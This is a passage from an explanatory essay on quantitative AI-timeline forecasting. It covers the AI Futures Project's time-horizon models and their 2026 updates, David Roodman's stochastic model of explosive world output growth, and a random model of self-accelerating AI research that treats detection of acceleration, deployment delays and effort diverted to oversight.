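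A reader of the project's blog objected that any finite system must have a finite horizon, and proposed keeping the exponential trend and lowering the horizon required for full coding automation. The AI Futures Project called this a reasonable alternative. In the running example, an exponential path to a requirement of one and a third work-years takes 31 months, the same as the superexponential path to 125 work-years. Measuring the horizon along the way could distinguish the two versions, because after two years it would be about 770 hours on the exponential path and about 5,000 hours on the superexponential path.

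### The starting horizon and the fit to the past

Titotal also pointed out that the explosion time, T₁/(1 − d), does not depend on the starting horizon. With Lifland's median inputs, the superexponential curve rises from 15 minutes to ten work-years in 37 months. Starting from 15 nanoseconds instead would add 36 doublings but only eight months.

The authors reply that anyone who changes the starting horizon should also change the first doubling time. They think the doubling time depends on how capable AI already is, so a lower starting horizon should come with a slower first doubling. Under that rule, a curve that passes a 15-minute horizon with a doubling time of 4.5 months would have been at 15 nanoseconds about 160 years earlier.

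This answers the extreme case, but ordinary measurement error can still shift the forecast. Suppose the true starting horizon was 7.5 minutes instead of 15. Lifland and Jurkovic's program as written would delay the crossing by less than a month. Their rule would make the first doubling take five months and delay the crossing by the same amount. They treated the starting horizon as exact and say that adding uncertainty about it would make little difference. That is true of their program, but less true if they apply their rule to measurement errors.

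A third criticism was that the model's superexponential curve fitted METR's earlier measurements poorly when titotal ran the model backwards. The model also implied that AI assistance had slowed research in 2022, which contradicted the authors' own estimates. The interpolation mistake caused much of this. Fixing the mistake makes the superexponential curve fit the old data better and the exponential curve fit them worse.

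The authors call the improved fit partly luck, since they had not checked it before publication. They also give past data little weight in choosing between curves, because the record is short and noisy and their case for acceleration concerns much longer horizons. By the same reasoning, a good fit isn't strong evidence for the curve. They blurred this point in their publicity when they compared new measurements with the curve on the *AI 2027* website, which was a separate illustration and did not come from the model. That curve also contained a coding error of its own, for which they apologised.

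Titotal advised people to avoid plans that depend on any such model. The AI Futures Project replied that decisions such as whether to start law school already depend on a guess about AI timelines, and that a flawed explicit model is better than intuition alone.

### The December 2025 model

The AI Futures Project released a new version, the AI Futures Model, at the end of December 2025. Its main milestone is the automated coder, which the project defines as the point where a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

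The new model treats the time horizon as a function of effective compute instead of the date, as Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor for better algorithms and data. The first doubling of the horizon takes some number of orders of magnitude of effective compute, and each later doubling takes d times as many as the one before. The horizon an automated coder needs therefore corresponds to a level of effective compute, and the model forecasts when companies will reach that level.

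The geometric formula still applies, but its unit is orders of magnitude of effective compute instead of months. The change does not affect the forecast if effective compute grows steadily. Lifland expects investment, chip production and the number of researchers to grow more slowly within a few years if AI has not automated much work by then. That slowdown would lengthen the remaining waits, while AI-assisted research would shorten them. The simulations again draw values for the uncertain inputs and calculate one trajectory from each set.

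With Lifland's median inputs, the new model gives a superhuman coder in December 2031. That is five years later than the April model's superexponential run and just over three years later than its exponential one. He divides the five years as follows:

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Less benefit from AI-assisted research before full coding automation | 2 years |
| New estimates for other inputs, mostly for horizon growth | 1 year |
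| Slower growth in computing power and research staff | 1 year |
| Including the computing power that experiments need | 1 year |

The delay from AI-assisted research reflects both diminishing returns and a lower estimate of how much AI helps along the way. The limit on experiments matters because extra AI programmers can write more experiments but do not supply the computing power to run them.

Most of the five-year change therefore came from rebuilding the model, and little came from new measurements. Uncertainty about the model's structure was about as large as many of the uncertainties included in the April simulations, but extra draws would not have revealed it. The probability of a superhuman coder by August 2027 was 50% in the old model and is 9% in the new one.

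Lifland also allowed for unknown mistakes. With his inputs, the model's median for full coding automation was late 2030, but he moved his own median to mid-2032. His 10th percentile was mid-2027 and his 90th was 2085. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025, when his overall median was later than either model's, and he thinks it improved his forecast.

The forecast still depends heavily on the shape of the curve. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, found that replacing superexponential with exponential growth, with his other inputs unchanged, moved the forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. He has also asked whether the model should include a yearly chance that a new approach to AI changes the slope, which would be a version of the random future breaks described for Epoch's index.

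### Updates in 2026 and the pace of *AI 2027*

Soon after releasing the new model, the project said events would probably take a few years longer than in *AI 2027*. Lifland attributed 0.6 years of the five-year delay to 80% horizons growing more slowly than his earlier median inputs predicted.

Such a verdict can change quickly, as a rough check against METR's later measurements shows. Starting from an 80% horizon of 15 minutes in late February 2025, the April model's median inputs give 87 minutes by early February 2026 on the exponential curve and 102 minutes on the superexponential one, not counting any speed-up from AI research. Claude Opus 4.6, released that month, had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes. By early May, the two curves had reached 2.3 and 3.2 hours, and METR had measured Claude Mythos Preview at 3.1 hours. In three months, the measured horizon went from below both curves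 to almost level with the faster one, although METR had changed its tasks and its fitting method since the starting measurement.

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder also moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount, partly because the project switched to METR's newer task suite. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. It added methods based on AI companies' revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers, and the project said it had become somewhat more confident.

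In his AXRP interview that month, Lifland put about 90% probability on superexponential growth in effective compute, double his original weight, with a wide range for how strongly it accelerates. That range includes a d of 0.99, which counts as superexponential but hardly differs from exponential growth over the doublings that matter, so the forecast still includes slow runs despite the higher weight.

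The AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of measurements should reduce the forecast's uncertainty on average, but could increase it if the crossing began to look later. In the model, computing power and research staff grow more slowly in later years, so the same uncertainty about the threshold's height spans more time, as in the earlier example of slowing training compute. A forecaster who learns that the threshold lies beyond the fast-growth period may therefore have to give a wider range of dates despite knowing more about its height.

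## Roodman's diffusion model of world output

The economist David Roodman built a model of world output that can explode, meaning it reaches infinity at a finite date, as the AI Futures Project's superexponential curves do. Unlike those smooth curves, his model includes process noise. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) fits the model to gross world product (GWP), the value of everything the world produces in a year, from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In the fitted model, an explosion is nearly certain, with a median date of 2047.

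Roodman did this work for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know whether the long-run pattern of growth could inform its view of the future. Population growth is slowing and poorer countries are catching up with richer ones, so a reasonable forecast is that world economic growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less this century. AI that could do most human work might break that pattern. Roodman looked for an outside view of such a break, meaning an estimate based on past changes in growth rather than the details of AI research. Early doublings of gross world product probably took millennia, while the latest took only from 2000 to 2019. In a less technical account, *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), he names AI as the most plausible source of another explosion in growth if the long-run pattern continues.

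In 1960, the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues found a similar pattern in world population. They extended their curve to the point where population became infinite and dated it to Friday, 13 November 2026, apparently as a joke.

### An equation in which size sets the pace

Without noise, the growth rate in Roodman's model depends only on Y, the current level of GWP:

growth rate = sY^B + δ

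The first term represents output that people reinvest to produce more output, and δ is a small constant loss. B is the scale effect. If B is zero, growth is exponential. If B is positive, a larger economy grows faster, and Y can reach infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%, and each doubling takes about 32% less time than the one before. Apart from the small loss term, this is the AI Futures Project's formula with a d of 0.68 instead of 0.9.

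The economic argument for a positive B is that one person's use of an idea doesn't stop anyone else from using it. If an economy doubles its workers, machines and skills in one generation, its output doubles. If its technology also becomes twice as productive, output quadruples. The economy can then reinvest four times as much in the next generation. In Roodman's illustration, this triples every input, including technology, and output rises ninefold.

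The full model adds random shocks:

dY = (sY^(1+B) + δY) dt + σ√(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

Here dW is a tiny step of a Brownian motion. Roodman chose the size of the noise term so that the equation would have an exact solution, and this choice ties the noise to the level of output. With his preferred estimates, one year's noise is about 0.5% of output when output is at its 10,000 BCE level and about 10% when it is at its 2019 level. He warns that this inflexibility may distort the fit's estimate of how random history was.

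### Explosion as a fall to zero

A change of variable turns the explosion into an ordinary first-passage problem. Let X = Y^(−B). As output rises, X falls, and infinite output corresponds to X = 0. Without noise or depreciation, X falls by the same amount, Bs, every year, so it must reach zero at a finite date. With them, it follows:

dX = (bX + c) dt + √(2aX) dW

where a = σ²B²/2, b = −Bδ and c = −Bs + σ²B(B + 1)/2. The second part of c appears because the transformation is curved, so shocks that leave Y unchanged on average raise X slightly. In the preferred fit, this offsets about a ninth of the downward drift.

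The mathematician William Feller studied this square-root diffusion in 1951, and financial economists later adopted it as the Cox–Ingersoll–Ross model. Its noise disappears at zero, which leaves only the constant drift c. In Roodman's fit, c is negative, so a path that reaches zero can't rise again.

The chance of an explosion within t years also has an exact formula:

P(explosion by t) = 1 − F(X₀/(a t̃))

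F is the cumulative gamma distribution with shape k = 1 − c/a. The variable t̃ = (1 − e^(−bt))/b stays within 1% of t for the first thousand years. In the preferred fit, k is 23.8 and X₀/a is 648 in 2019. The median of that gamma distribution is about 23.5, so the median wait is 648/23.5, or 27.6 years, and the median year is 2047.

Because of the loss term, if output falls low enough, depreciation outweighs reinvestment and the economy may shrink forever. *Dynamics of a birth-death process based on combinatorial innovation* (2019) finds a similar split in a different random model, in which new goods come from combinations of old ones. The number of goods either reaches infinity in finite time or falls to zero, and the first outcome is certain if goods never go extinct.

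### Estimates and forecast

Roodman's GWP series combines other scholars' estimates of population and income per person. In 1990 dollars, it starts at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE (4 million people at a subsistence income of $400 a year) and ends at $73.6 trillion in 2019. He estimated the parameters by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observations most probable, each given the one before it. This method handles unequal gaps between observations, which matters because the first two are 5,000 years apart and the last two are nine years apart.

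He fitted the model to four versions of the series.

| Data | Scale effect B | Chance of never exploding, from the first date | Median explosion year, from 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 1 million BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.52 | 98% | 2060 |
| From 1 million BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.63 | 61% | 2041 |
| From 10,000 BCE, yearly after 1950 | 0.43 | 15% | 2073 |
| From 10,000 BCE, every ten years after 1950 | 0.55 | 1.6 in ten billion | 2047 |

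Roodman mildly prefers the last version. It starts after the development of language, which probably changed how ideas spread, and it leaves out yearly ups and downs that may soon reverse and would make B look too small. A test rejects constant exponential growth in all four versions.

The standard error of the 2047 median is about eight years, which gives a 95% range of 2031 to 2063. Process noise adds to this uncertainty. If the parameters are treated as exact, the formula gives a 5% chance of an explosion by 2039 and a 95% chance by 2059. The chance that none has occurred by 2100 is about one in 200,000.

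The right tail is an extremely steep power law. The probability that output has not yet exploded eventually falls as t^(−k), so doubling an already long wait cuts it by a factor of about 14 million. After tens of thousands of years, it levels off at the probability that output never explodes, which Roodman puts at about 10^(−69). That figure assumes the equation and its parameters are correct.

### The Industrial Revolution and the steady decades

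To check the fit, Roodman simulated 10,000 histories from 10,000 BCE, varying the parameters to reflect the uncertainty in his estimates. Actual GWP stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of these simulations. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because Roodman fitted the parameters to the same record and the simulated histories differ enormously. In a separate set of 20, one explodes by 3000 BCE and others still haven't by 5000 CE. Actual GWP can stay near the middle of such a wide range even if the model is wrong about growth over the next decade or century.

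A stricter test finds each observation's percentile in the distribution the model predicts from the previous one. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly from 0 to 100 and form no pattern over time. The preferred fit passes the test for evenness (p = 0.49) but fails the one for independence (p = 0.007). With yearly data after 1950, it fails both.

The next table, calculated from Roodman's data and preferred estimates, shows the pattern behind that failure. The last column gives the approximate percentile of the actual outcome in the distribution predicted from the start of the period.

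| Period | Growth rate implied by GWP at the start | Actual average growth | Percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1870 | 0.6% | 0.8% | 73rd |
| 1870–1913 | 0.7% | 2.1% | 99th |
| 1960–1970 | 2.2% | 5.0% | 92nd |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.1% | 43rd |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.6% | 22nd |

These estimates use the whole record, but Roodman also refitted the model at each date using only earlier data. When the model was fitted to data up to 1700, actual GWP in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The values for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. Three such high values in a row suggest that the Industrial Revolution was a real break with earlier growth, even though it looks like a small deviation from a straight line on a suitably stretched chart.

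The four observations since 1990 are all low. GWP has kept growing, but its growth rate hasn't risen with its size. *The Insecure Future of the World Economic Growth* (2015) finds that the growth rate of world GDP is approaching a constant, which would make growth exponential. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012) models accelerating growth, but only from 1 CE to 1973.

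The model assumes so much noise that the recent shortfall in growth looks less significant than it is. At the 2019 level of output, the equation implies a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in yearly growth, but the standard deviation in Roodman's data from 2000 to 2019 was about 1.4 points. Under the model's assumed noise, growth as slow as in the 2010s has a better than one in five chance of occurring by luck. If the noise were closer to what economists have observed, the same shortfall would be strong evidence that the drift is too high.

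### Old data, different eras and slower population growth

GWP figures for dates as early as 5000 BCE are not measurements and rest on rough population estimates. Roodman filled gaps in income per person by assuming that income rose and fell with population. He gave the oldest observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He also tried raising or lowering all the figures together, each in line with its uncertainty, which can shift the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7 but barely affects recent ones. This moved the median only to 2043 or 2050, so errors shared by all the ancient figures are not a serious problem.

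The final years of the record have more influence. When Roodman ended the series in 2000, the median explosion year was 2031. Adding data through 2019 moved the median to 2047, so the median wait fell only from 31 years to 28. Using the economist Brad De Long's historical estimates instead, also ending in 2000, gave a median of 2022, and no explosion had occurred by the end of that year.

A second objection is that the same four parameters must describe early farmers, factory workers and software companies. For most of history, extra output mainly supported more people, and income per person hardly rose. A one-variable equation can't represent that interaction between population and income. In the version that starts a million years ago, only one of 99 simulated histories explodes, and the rest die out. Either humanity was very lucky or the equation leaves out something important, and Roodman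 says the equation is surely incomplete.

The median explosion year also depends on the quantity modeled. It is 2175 for population and 2028 for GWP per person, although the model fits GWP per person badly. Roodman considers GWP the most suitable quantity because people reinvest output, whereas population alone doesn't produce more population.

The strongest evidence against the model is population growth, which peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since halved, even as output kept rising. Davidson focuses on this point in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, where he calls the forecast aggressive. The model in effect assumes that population is limited by a lack of output, so a richer world has more people, who then produce more ideas. Without that assumption, the model produces slower growth.

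Davidson also objects that the model overpredicts recent growth, and that even with data up to 2019, its median forecast for growth in 2020 was 7%. World output had grown by 2.9% in 2019. The model makes this error because its drift depends only on the level of GWP. Ten years of steady 3% growth raise the forecast for the eleventh year because output is now larger, and they lower it only through their small effect on the estimated parameters.

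The model is poor evidence about when advanced AI will arrive because it contains no measure of AI capability, and an explosion in 2047 would need some cause that the equation doesn't describe. It better supports the claim that if AI systems could do the work of researchers and other workers, people could turn extra output directly into more AI systems, and the feedback that once ran through population growth could resume. A commenter on Davidson's post describes this line of research as an outside-view check on the idea that AI could be transformative, which many people hold because they think AI is unlike anything before it.

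### What infinite output could mean

Roodman doesn't expect output to become infinite. He cites Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, for the view that an infinity in a model marks a coming change of regime, when some neglected factor starts to matter. He suggests three such factors. Real innovations take time to spread, whereas in the equation they take effect instantly. People would change how much they invest and consume as growth accelerated. And the economy depends on a limited flow of energy from the sun and the earth's interior.

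The first factor rules out infinite output but not an enormous expansion. A smooth version of the curve reaches $500 trillion, ten times the GWP of 2007, in 2037, ten years before the explosion date. A forecaster can use a level like this as a threshold that could actually occur.

The third factor could reverse the outcome. Roodman simulated an economy with several inputs and added natural resources that renew slowly and are depleted by production. Output took off about a thousand years earlier than in the same economy with fixed resources, but production then exhausted the renewable resources and output collapsed to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because people would respond to the depletion, but the simulation shows that a model of accelerating growth doesn't have to end in infinite output.

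Roodman concludes that the infinities are a sign of instability. When growth feeds on itself, small differences can lead to a boom or a collapse, and he thinks AI could cause either. This interpretation is more defensible than the date of 2047 but much less specific. It gives a forecaster reason to widen the distribution in both directions, but no estimate of how much.

He also questions whether steady growth deserves to be the default. In Robert Solow's standard growth model, steady growth follows from assuming, without explanation, that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates. Once output can affect every input, constant growth is generally unstable. The recent steadiness could therefore be a pause lasting a century or so, though Roodman accepts that it could also be a permanent change and that nobody can yet tell which.

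### Whether size explains changing growth

In one sense, the model is an answer to the objection that AI forecasts wrongly assume a fixed growth rate. Its growth rate rises from under 0.02% a year to 7%, but the explosion date has an exact probability distribution.

But the model's parameters are fixed, so its growth rate changes only because GWP does. The drift of Epoch's index, by contrast, could vary with time, through breaks or gradual wandering. In an earlier abstract, Roodman asks whether growth is superexponential or exponential with occasional step changes in its rate. His test against constant growth can't settle this, because it compares his equation with a single exponential rate for the whole period, not a series of steps. The economist Robin Hanson had fitted a version of the second view in 2000, modeling world output as a sum of exponential terms that dominate in turn. The next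 phase in Hanson's model has a doubling time measured in days, so his approach also allows for an explosion, but its timing depends on when a new phase begins.

A single historical record of world output can hardly distinguish these explanations. GWP has nearly always risen over time, so any growth rate that increased with the date will also look as if it increased with the size of the economy. Separating the two effects would require economies that reached the same size at different dates. Roodman considered using separate records for the continents, but those for the Americas and Africa were too short or uncertain, and Eurasia dominates the world total. The best available evidence is growth since about 1970, when GWP kept rising but its growth rate did not, and this counts against his equation.

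A forecaster could respond by giving some probability to steady growth from now on. Putting 40% on steady growth and 60% on Roodman's preferred fit moves the median explosion date from 2047 to 2053 and raises the chance of no explosion from about 10^(−69) to 40%. If steady growth gets more than 50%, there is no median date.

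## A random model of self-accelerating AI research

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) model how better AI speeds up the research that produces still better AI, a feedback that Roodman's equation leaves out. In their model, improvements to AI software arrive at random, and more often as the software gets better. The threshold is infinite capability, and the time when it is reached is called the explosion time. Li and colleagues derive the exact distribution of this time and calculate how early an observer could tell that progress was accelerating.

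Their results in months depend on borrowed estimates and on a freely chosen size for each improvement. They warn that these numbers illustrate their theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

### The feedback equation and the returns ratio

The starting equation comes from a working paper by Alan Chan, Geoffrey Hinton and 20 others, which GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026) summarises for policymakers. It gives the rate at which software quality A improves when the effective amount of research labour is E:

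dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much progress extra labour brings, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

Chan and colleagues' central estimates are 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so ε is 0.39. When A doubles, the research workforce doubles too, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^1.40, or 2.64. Ideas have also become harder to find, which divides it by 2^1.01, or 2.01. Together, these effects raise the growth rate by 31%, so the next doubling takes 24% less time.

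The returns ratio r is λ/β, here 1.386. If r is above 1, the extra labour outweighs the extra difficulty, each doubling is quicker than the last, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. If r is exactly 1, the two effects cancel and growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last.

This is the AI Futures Project's superexponential formula with d = 0.76. Chan and colleagues start from a first doubling of 4.5 months and find that nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time progress is more than ten times as fast. Infinitely many doublings would take 19.0 months. Much like Roodman, they regard the infinity as the point where the model breaks down.

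### Improvements that arrive at random

Li and colleagues replace this smooth growth with separate improvements, each of which multiplies A by some factor. The wait for the next improvement follows an exponential distribution, and the average wait falls as A rises. Because the distribution is exponential, the expected remaining wait is the same however long researchers have already waited.

Suppose every improvement doubles A. The first wait averages 4.5 months, the second 3.4, the third 2.6, and so on, with each average 0.76 times the one before. The explosion time is the sum of all these random waits:

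explosion time = 4.5 × (e₀ + 0.76e₁ + 0.76²e₂ + ...)

Each e is an independent draw from an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The average waits add up to 19.0 months, the same as in the smooth calculation. The standard deviation of the total is 7.0 months, and the first wait accounts for 42% of the variance because the later waits are short.

With r above 1, the average waits shrink geometrically, so their sum is finite and an explosion is certain. With r at 1, every wait averages 4.5 months, and with r below 1, the waits get longer. In both cases, infinitely many waits take forever, so no explosion happens. Randomness therefore affects only when an explosion happens. Unlike output in Roodman's model, capability here can't fall, so bad luck can delay an explosion but not prevent it.

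Their result also rules out an explosion if improvements can't arrive faster than some maximum rate, because the waits between them then stop shrinking. Chan and colleagues expect physical limits to eventually push r below 1.

The size of each improvement strongly affects the distribution. Li and colleagues fix the initial growth rate at a level that would double A in 4.5 months if the rate never rose. With very small improvements, the model approaches a smooth curve that explodes after 16.7 months. This is earlier than 19.0 months because the rate rises during the first doubling, which then takes only 3.9 months.

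| Size of each improvement | Mean (months) | 5% | 95% | Chance of explosion within a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | effectively zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| Doubling | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
| Tenfold | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

Larger improvements widen the distribution of crossing times on both sides, because there are fewer random waits to average out. They also raise the mean, because research continues at the old pace until the next improvement arrives. Jumps had a similar effect in the inverse Gaussian section.

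Improvements of equal size give the narrowest possible distribution for a given mean. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation is 37% of the mean. Li and colleagues find an exact gamma distribution for one case where the sizes vary, and its standard deviation is 49% of the mean, at the same mean. Nobody has measured how large a typical improvement is or settled what counts as one, so forecasters can't yet use data to choose between the rows of the table.

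### An exponential tail or a 1/t tail

When r is known, the distribution of the time to an explosion has an exponential right tail. A very late explosion almost always begins with a very long first wait, because that wait has the longest average. For doubling-sized improvements, the chance that the explosion has not yet happened eventually falls by a factor of 2.7 every 4.5 months.

The tail of the explosion time is far thicker when r is uncertain. Without random arrivals, the explosion time is 1/(εg), where g is the initial growth rate of 0.154 a month. If the forecaster gives some probability density to values of ε near zero, the tail falls as 1/t, just as it does for an ordinary trend whose drift might be near zero. Li and colleagues show that random arrivals do not change the size of this tail. The mean wait is therefore infinite, even though an explosion is certain for every r above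 1.

In this example, the logarithm of r follows a normal distribution, with a 90% interval for r of 0.727 to 2.094, which matches one published estimate. There is a 74% chance that r is above 1, and in those cases the median explosion time without random arrivals is 17.3 months. The next table compares the right tail of these explosion times with the right tail when r is known to be 1.386 and each improvement is a doubling.

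| Wait longer than | r known | r uncertain but above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | one in 7,000 | 15% |
| 10 years | one in four billion | 7.4% |
| 100 years | effectively zero | 0.7% |

The 7.4% comes entirely from values of r between 1 and about 1.05. These percentages leave out the 26% chance that r is 1 or less. Including it moves the median to about 27 months and raises the chance of no explosion within ten years to 31%.

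Progress in this model can be fast even when the explosion comes late. When r is exactly 1, A never becomes infinite, but it still doubles every 4.5 months and grows 512-fold in 40.5 months. When r is 1.386, the smooth curve takes 15 months to grow that much. For any r of at least 1, the wait for a 512-fold improvement is therefore at most 40.5 months, apart from random delays, and it doesn't have the 1/t tail of the explosion time. A forecaster interested in a finite threshold, such as AI that can do all the work of human researchers, shouldn't use that tail.

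### Whether r is above 1

The evidence on r is weak. Dong Jing (2026), in a Chinese press report on Chan and colleagues' paper, gives central estimates of about 1.2 to 1.9 from historical data on three areas of AI research. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, stress that the ranges around such estimates extend below 1 and that the data behind them are poor. For language models, they measured research effort by the number of published papers in natural language processing, which leaves out work in other areas of AI that also contributed to progress.

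The estimates also describe research done by people, so they may not apply once AI does the work, especially if experiments need computing power that extra AI researchers can't supply.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models research as a set of tasks that AI gradually takes over. With computing power and human labour fixed, a self-sustaining acceleration requires AI both to become able to do more of the tasks and to use less computing power on those it already does. Neither kind of progress can make up for a lack of the other. Tadepalli estimates that capability is probably improving fast enough, but that efficiency is improving at very close to the minimum rate needed. The acceleration occurs in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about whether it occurs.

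A forecaster who used 49% instead of the illustrative 74% would have no median explosion date. A small change in the evidence about efficiency could therefore move the median between "never" and a date within a few years.

Feedback outside software could also push growth over the threshold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one research sector help the others and higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if these feedback loops together overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces an explosion within six years. An r estimated from software alone might therefore be too low for the whole economy, although this wider feedback would probably be slower.

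### Why the remaining wait stays uncertain

Li and colleagues also ask how a forecast changes as the explosion approaches. Each doubling takes, on average, 0.76 times as long as the one before. After each doubling, the remaining time therefore has the same distribution as it had after the previous one, scaled by 0.76. Its mean and standard deviation shrink by the same factor, so the standard deviation stays at 37% of the mean.

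At the start, for example, the expected remaining time is 19.0 months. If 4.5 months pass without an improvement, it is still 19.0 months because the exponential wait is memoryless, so the expected date has moved 4.5 months later. When the first doubling arrives, the expected remaining time drops to 14.5 months. The forecast date moves later between improvements and jumps earlier whenever one arrives, even though the forecaster knows every parameter.

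In the inverse Gaussian model, relative uncertainty grows as the threshold gets closer. In the running example, the standard deviation starts at 30% of the mean wait and rises to 58% when only one doubling remains. In both models, approaching the threshold narrows the range of dates in months without making the forecast precise relative to the time left. Watching progress can still reduce uncertainty about r, which Li and colleagues treat separately.

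For doubling-sized improvements, the remaining time averages 4.22 times the current expected doubling time, but has a 5% chance of being less than 2.15 times that doubling time. A response that takes twelve months and must be ready in time with 95% probability therefore has to start while the expected doubling time is at least 12/2.15, or about 5.6 months.

The illustration begins with a doubling time of 4.5 months. A team that started a twelve-month response then would already have a 14% chance of finishing too late, even though the mean explosion time is 19 months. It would have needed to start one doubling earlier, when the expected doubling time was 5.9 months. Li and colleagues conclude that a plan based on their model should be tied to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

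### Telling acceleration from steady growth

GovAI's first priority for policymakers is obtaining visibility into the automation of AI research. Li and colleagues calculate how quickly an observer could detect an acceleration under very favourable conditions. The observer sees every improvement and exactly when it arrived. They know the initial rate of improvements and exactly how much each improvement would speed up the next if progress were accelerating. Any acceleration began at the start of the record. The observer decides once, after a predetermined number of improvements, whether progress is steady or accelerating, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

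Let ℓ be the amount by which each improvement raises the logarithm of the arrival rate. After k improvements, the logarithm of the rate differs from its steady value by kℓ, and the evidence from the next wait is roughly proportional to the square of that difference. Adding up the evidence from n waits gives a total proportional to ℓ²n³. A reliable decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ². For small ℓ, the number of improvements needed is:

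n ≈ 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

Li and colleagues call this a cube-root law. If each improvement is an eighth as large on the logarithmic scale, the observer needs four times as many, so half as much total progress occurs before detection. Many small improvements therefore give earlier warning than a few large ones.

The next table gives their exact results for r = 1.386 and how much faster improvements arrive by the time of detection. Brackets show the 5th and 95th percentiles.

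| Size of each improvement | Number needed | Mean time to detection (months) | Speed-up by then | Mean time left (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 times | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 times | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 11 times | 1.7 (0.85–2.8) |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 89 times | 0.3 (0.08–0.64) |

Even in the most favourable case, the observer has only about ten months left, but the response takes twelve. For doubling-sized improvements, the observer decides only after progress has become more than ten times as fast. Waiting for this standard of proof from the timing of improvements would mean starting the response too late in every row.

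A real observer would face a harder problem. Li and colleagues' calculations suggest that an observer who doesn't know the initial rate needs about 1.6 times as many improvements, though they haven't proved this. If the degree of acceleration is unknown and could be arbitrarily small, no test with a fixed number of improvements can guarantee a low error rate. Checking the data after every improvement, instead of deciding once, creates more chances of a false alarm. Detecting an acceleration that begins partway through the record is a separate problem.

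Improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts that one of its AI models had produced, then withdrew three after someone found a sign error. Anyone who counted each manuscript as an improvement would have had to correct the count within days, and still wouldn't know which results made later research faster. OpenAI had also reported 3.1 days of work by coding agents for every human workday in its research organisation. Li and colleagues point out that this ratio measures activity and doesn't give an estimate of E or r.

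The cube-root law limits only what an observer can learn from the timing of improvements. GovAI wants companies to report how much of their research AI does and how they allocate research spending. Such data could help estimate λ and β directly, possibly before the acceleration shows in the pace of progress.

### Deployment delays and diverted effort

In the equation so far, a better AI system contributes to research the moment it exists. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy it first. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D, so that research labour depends on the AI of D months ago, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on current software quality:

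dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

With any fixed delay of D months, however short, A stays finite at every date, whatever the value of r. During the first D months, the labour comes entirely from AI systems that existed before the start, so A can grow only by a finite amount. During the next D months, the labour comes from systems built in the first period, whose capability is also finite, so A again grows by a finite amount. The same argument applies to each later period, and only finitely many periods fit before any given date. Li and colleagues prove that the version with random arrivals doesn't explode either.

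Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, reaches the same conclusion more generally. He calls the time taken by each cycle of the feedback loop the generation time, and shows that growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if this time rapidly approaches zero. Conversely, a diagram in the paper illustrates how even improvements of a fixed size can produce an explosion if the generation time shrinks fast enough.

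Growth with a delay can still be extremely fast. If r is above 1, the logarithm of A eventually grows by a factor of r every D months. With a three-month delay and r at 1.386, the total number of doublings of A doubles about every 6.4 months.

However, the delay does postpone finite thresholds. If capability was flat for the three months before the start, as Li and colleagues assume in their example, a numerical solution of the equation reaches a 512-fold improvement after about 31 months, compared with 15 months without the delay. For someone preparing for a particular level of capability, those 16 months matter more than the removal of the infinity. The result also depends on where the delay enters the equation. If some improvements sped up research immediately, such as better code that researchers could use the same day, they could restore the explosion.

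If developers permanently assign 20% of their AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the explosion comes 37% later but isn't prevented. To prevent it in the model, the diverted share has to grow with capability. At the central estimates, diverting 47% when A reaches ten times its starting level and 85% at a thousand times turns the explosion into exponential growth. Li and colleagues caution that this wouldn't ensure adequate oversight. In one of their examples, growth is only exponential and nearly all the labour eventually goes to oversight, but oversight still falls further behind capability because oversight research gets harder too quickly.

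### Difficulty that rises towards a limit

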